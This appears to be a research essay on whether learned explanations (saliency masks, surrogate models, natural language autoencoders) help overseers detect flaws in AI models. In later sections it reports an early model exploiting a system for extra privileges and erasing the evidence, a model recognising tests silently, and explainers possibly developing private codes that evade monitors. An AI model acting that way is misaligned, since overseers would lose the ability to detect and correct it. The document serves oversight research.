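When zeros replace the removed inputs, the two policies have identical masks, so inspecting the masks can't reveal the flaw. When random draws replace the removed inputs, the original always needs two inputs and the copy needs only one. An overseer who saw only the white line highlighted at every road works would have good reason to investigate.

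### Cues planted in image classifiers

Researchers have mostly run such tests on image classifiers, and the best-known result is negative. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on a cue they had added to the data, and then tested three kinds of explanation: scores for each input, tests for human concepts, and lists of influential training examples. None was effective at detecting the cue when the user didn't know about it in advance, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The input scores also sometimes pointed to a spurious cue that the model did not rely on.

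Blur is hard to show with any mask, because a mask marks places in the image and blur is a property of a whole region. Someone who saw the background highlighted might guess that the model was using the trees rather than the blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more hopeful, concluding that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But both papers compare explanations of models that rely on the cue with explanations of models that don't, and an overseer usually has only one policy, without a version that ignores the cue to compare it with.

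Some older saliency maps failed a more basic test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, describes a 2018 experiment that replaced the weights in some layers of a network with random ones. For some methods and layers, the maps looked much the same afterwards, so they can't reveal a flaw that those layers have learned.

More recent tests have gone better, although the experimenters knew which flaw to look for. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) added a watermark to images used with a classifier that told zebras from horses. When about a quarter of the images carried it, accuracy on marked and clean test images differed by 3.6%. The watermark already ranked between second and third, on average, among 12 segments of the image, so the maps had picked up the shortcut while it still had little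 effect on accuracy. But the researchers had chosen which segments to measure, and an overseer who didn't suspect a watermark might not have included it.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a demonstration with a white square in the corner of every automobile picture. On marked images, the peak of a simple saliency map fell on the square 96% of the time, and that of Grad-CAM 100% of the time. On images without the square, the peaks fell on the same corner 56% and 92% of the time. The textbook counts these as successes too, because the model still depends on that corner. This is reasonable, since the missing square may be why the model doesn't answer "automobile". But a person who didn't know about the square would see a highlight on an empty corner and have to guess what the model had learned to detect there.

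### Tests on policies, and what people do with the highlights

No published study seems to have planted a flaw in a policy and then tested whether learned masks reveal it to people who don't know about it. The closest recent work is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Beylier, Selder and colleagues added up a saliency map's scores for each object (all the pixels of the paddle in Pong, for example) and tracked the totals during training. They also deliberately varied the training conditions. In one study they changed the rewards in a version of Pong, and in another they trained a simulated human body that received both images and signals about its own posture. The totals helped them diagnose strategies that the rewards had unintentionally encouraged, and policies that depended too much on a redundant sense.

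Beylier and colleagues knew which conditions they had changed, so the test wasn't blind. Their method passes credit backwards through the network rather than using a trained selector. They also say that such totals can't show on their own that a policy uses what the map highlights, so they paired the totals with tests of behaviour.

The most encouraging case for learned masks is still Shi and colleagues' example of the corner beside the lake, where the mask helped to explain why the car got stuck. But anyone could already see that failure, and an overseer wants to find the flaw while the car is still driving well.

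There is little direct evidence of how people use learned masks on policies. Researchers' use of saliency maps is not reassuring, since only three of the 46 claims based on them that Atrey and colleagues collected came with further experiments. Beylier and colleagues warn that relying on a few maps of a finished policy encourages storytelling and confirmation bias.

The user study in *The Mirror Agent Model* tested spoken plans rather than masks. Participants guessed a robot's goal while it announced some of its planned actions. They guessed correctly much sooner when it announced the most informative actions first than when it went through the plan forwards or backwards. The paper doesn't test its masks numerically, and it notes that saliency maps don't yet support common-sense reasoning very well. Even if masks did help people guess a policy's goal, they might still miss a flaw in how the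 policy chooses its actions.

### A blind audit through queries alone

A much more successful audit used no masks. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to audit models that predict outcomes for stroke patients. They trained eight clean models on records from a large trial, using four methods that ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. Each model takes 25 named inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and predicts either death within six months or the combined outcome of death or dependency at six months.

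They then made three flawed copies of each model by adding a function to its output:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x),$$

where $f$ is the clean model's prediction in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). There were three kinds of flaw:

- An under-predicted subgroup. For patients who met two or three conditions, $\delta = -1$, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
- A reversed risk factor. Here $\delta(x) = -2\,[f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}})]$, where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with that factor set to a reference value. A factor that used to raise the risk now lowers it by the same amount.
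- An implausible step. The log-odds jump up or down by 1 above an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

This made 32 models, and GPT-6 Astra audited each one in three separate sessions. It could write code and get the model's predictions for any patients it invented, but it had no access to the model's weights. It then had to list the model's problems and write a surrogate, a formula that reproduces the model's predictions. A typical session took 16 minutes and 12 rounds of code. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the answers before any session began, and a program applied them.

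The surrogates matched the models' predictions with a mean $R^2$ of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler formula fitted by an analyst reached 0.959. GPT-6 Astra also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 sessions. The three sessions on each model always agreed, so this counts as 23 of 24 flawed models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. It missed only the smallest reversal.

These results are the strongest evidence in favour of imitation. A system that could only query the models wrote accurate copies of them and found nearly every flaw, though no one had told it that there were any. Liu and Yang tried giving it access to the weights of two neural networks, but this made little difference. The $R^2$ was 0.951 with access and 0.947 with queries alone.

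The audit was easier than most that an overseer would face, though. The prompt didn't mention planted flaws, but it specified three kinds of problem to look for, the same three kinds that Liu and Yang had planted. A script they wrote found all 24 flaws, but they knew what to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of them. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what a language model would find if it weren't told the kinds of flaw in advance.

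The surrogates are also too long to read as explanations. Their median length was 128 terms, three times the analyst's 42. Liu and Yang describe such a formula as something people can test, rather than something a clinician could understand at a glance.

GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. It reported 1,132 problems, of which a program could check 1,089 against the model itself.

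| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|:--|:-:|:-:|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present, but smaller than the threshold set in advance | 412 | 38% |
| Present for some patients only | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Sixty percent of the reports failed under the rule set in advance. Liu and Yang defined the three classes of failure afterwards, and most of the failures were real but small steps in the predictions. The planted flaw was listed first in 68 of the 69 successful sessions, which would save an overseer a lot of sorting. But 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models also listed at least one problem. The first problem listed passed the check in only six of those 21 sessions, and in 11 it wasn't in the model at all. An overseer looking for a flaw could therefore start with the first problem listed, but couldn't tell from the list whether the model has a flaw.

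An accurate surrogate also reproduces any noise the model has learned. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. Of the relationships that remained after a check against the training data, 33% held, about the same as the 30% for a simple statistical scan.

### Free queries, recorded behaviour and single actions

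A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that a surrogate has captured what matters. Suppose road-works signs stand on only 1% of roads and the two lines bend independently. The surrogate "follow the white line" then disagrees with the driving policy only when the sign is up and the lines differ, which happens on 0.5% of roads. The variance of the action is 0.25, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.005}{0.25} = 0.98.$$

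This surrogate ignores the sign completely, yet its $R^2$ is slightly higher than the average in Liu and Yang's study.

Someone who only has recordings would need about 140 random roads for an even chance of seeing the two lines disagree once. If the lines always agreed in the recordings, no number of roads would be enough. An auditor who can choose the queries needs only two, because they can pick a road where the lines differ and query it with and without the sign. GPT-6 Astra could choose its queries, setting one risk factor at a time while holding the other 24 fixed, but a stand-in predictor trained on recorded actions cannot, even if it matches those actions just as well.

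Free queries are most useful when the inputs are few and have names. The driving policy has eight possible observations, so an auditor can try them all. With 25 clinical variables, it is still obvious what to vary. With a camera image, the auditor would first have to think of meaningful changes to test.

Finding a flaw in a model's behaviour is also easier than finding the reason for one action. Liu and Yang's surrogates could include single inputs and products of two inputs, and in that form the driving policy is exactly

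$$Y = B + SA - SB.$$

The flawed copy is $Y = B$, so an auditor with both formulas would see at once that it ignores the sign and the yellow line. At $S = A = B = 1$, however, the original's formula gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Two of its three terms contain the white line, which the policy didn't read, and they cancel. The sign-first and both-lines programs have the same formula, so even a perfect surrogate can't show which lines the policy used for this turn.

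If training or selection has pushed a policy to look acceptable, the policy may also behave well on the inputs auditors tend to try, which would weaken all evidence of this kind.

### Flagging the errors of a fast explainer

A trained explainer can also make ordinary mistakes, apart from any doubt about what its training rewards. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) studied networks trained to predict in one pass the scores that a slow method such as SHAP would give each input. Computing those scores exactly for $d$ inputs takes $2^d$ runs of the model, or about 34 million for 25 inputs. In one example, a model classified a restaurant review as negative. The slow method attributed this to the words "not amazing", but the fast explainer missed them and wrongly highlighted "better than".

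Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose two ways to flag such errors. One is to train several copies of the explainer from different random starting points and measure how much their scores vary for the same input. The other is to train another network to predict the explainer's error, using slower explanations as the reference. The user decides what share of inputs get the fast explanation alone. The rest, where the estimated error is highest, get a weighted average of the fast explanation and a slower one. They report that both measures perform almost as well as the best possible flag, which would require knowing the slow method's exact scores.

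This works well for mistakes that vary from one training run to the next, but not for mistakes that every run makes. The masks in the first table of this section include an example of each. At $S = A = B = 1$ with random draws, $\{S,A\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ are equally good, so retrained selectors might split evenly between them. The weights on $S$ and $B$ would then each have a variance of 1/4 and the weight on $A$ a variance of 0, for an average of 1/6, which is a useful warning that the mask is partly arbitrary. With zeros instead of random draws, every well-trained selector keeps only $B$, the one input the policy didn't read, so the variance is 0 and nothing is flagged.

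Predicting a fast explainer's error has a similar limit, because the error is measured against the output of a slower method such as SHAP. If SHAP gives the sign no credit for a turn, a fast explainer that does the same will count as accurate.

### Networks that put internal activity into words

Anthropic now uses trained explainer networks in its safety work, but they produce text instead of masks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks together. The first receives an activation, which is a list of numbers from inside a language model, and describes it in English. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that let it do this accurately. The arrangement is close to a selector and its stand-in, with a description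 in place of the mask and an activation in place of the action.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these networks to audit the language model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where it seemed to recognise a test without saying so. Such audits now commonly use these networks, according to Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In one investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had exploited a system to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The networks' output described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

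Anthropic expects to need such tools more as its models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the company's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write reveals less. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now built on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

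These networks have passed tests with planted secrets, but learned masks on policies have not yet been tested this way. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used language models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. For most of these models, they recovered the word by describing how the model's activations differed from those of the original. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests on a deliberately misaligned model, automated auditors did better with the networks' descriptions than without them.

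The main worry about masks also applies here. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding an activation shows only that the description contains enough information to identify it. They imagine a description that says the activation responds to words like "sorry" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second network may need only the part about words to rebuild the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

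*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner that supports this argument. They started one pair of networks on plausible descriptions and another on implausible ones. After training, the two pairs rebuilt activations almost equally well, accounting for 70% and 68% of the variation, but the rate of plausible claims was 7.6% for the first pair and 0.7% for the second.

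As with masks, joint training could also produce a private code, in which the second network learns to decode text that no person can read. The first network could also just quote the passage the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start the first network on ordinary summaries and penalise it for drifting from that style, and they have not yet seen either problem. Bazzani and Mossing also added a reward for true claims about the text. Using this reward briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague and full of hedges.

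The description may also reflect information stored in the explaining network rather than in the model it describes. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods of this kind in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions such as which currency a country uses. The better method answered 64% correctly when given activations from the language model Llama 3. Llama 3 also answered 64% correctly from the text alone, so the test couldn't show that the activations had contributed anything.

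The best way to address these doubts is to change the activation and see whether the model's output changes. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, the description suggested that a model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse". This shows that the activation influenced the choice of word, which the rebuilding score couldn't show.

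Descriptions have been less useful for finding out why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed a small language model 30 questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A second language model then read a description of the first one's activation and judged whether the mark had caused the error. Its judgements improved early in training, then levelled off, and none of the changes to the method clearly helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

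*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports similar evidence. The task was to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including these networks, did not improve predictions over reading the conversation alone, although tools of the same kind had clearly helped to find planted flaws. When an edit did change the behaviour, the description explicitly named the cause only 0.6% of the time. Usually it mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour without saying that one had led to the other.
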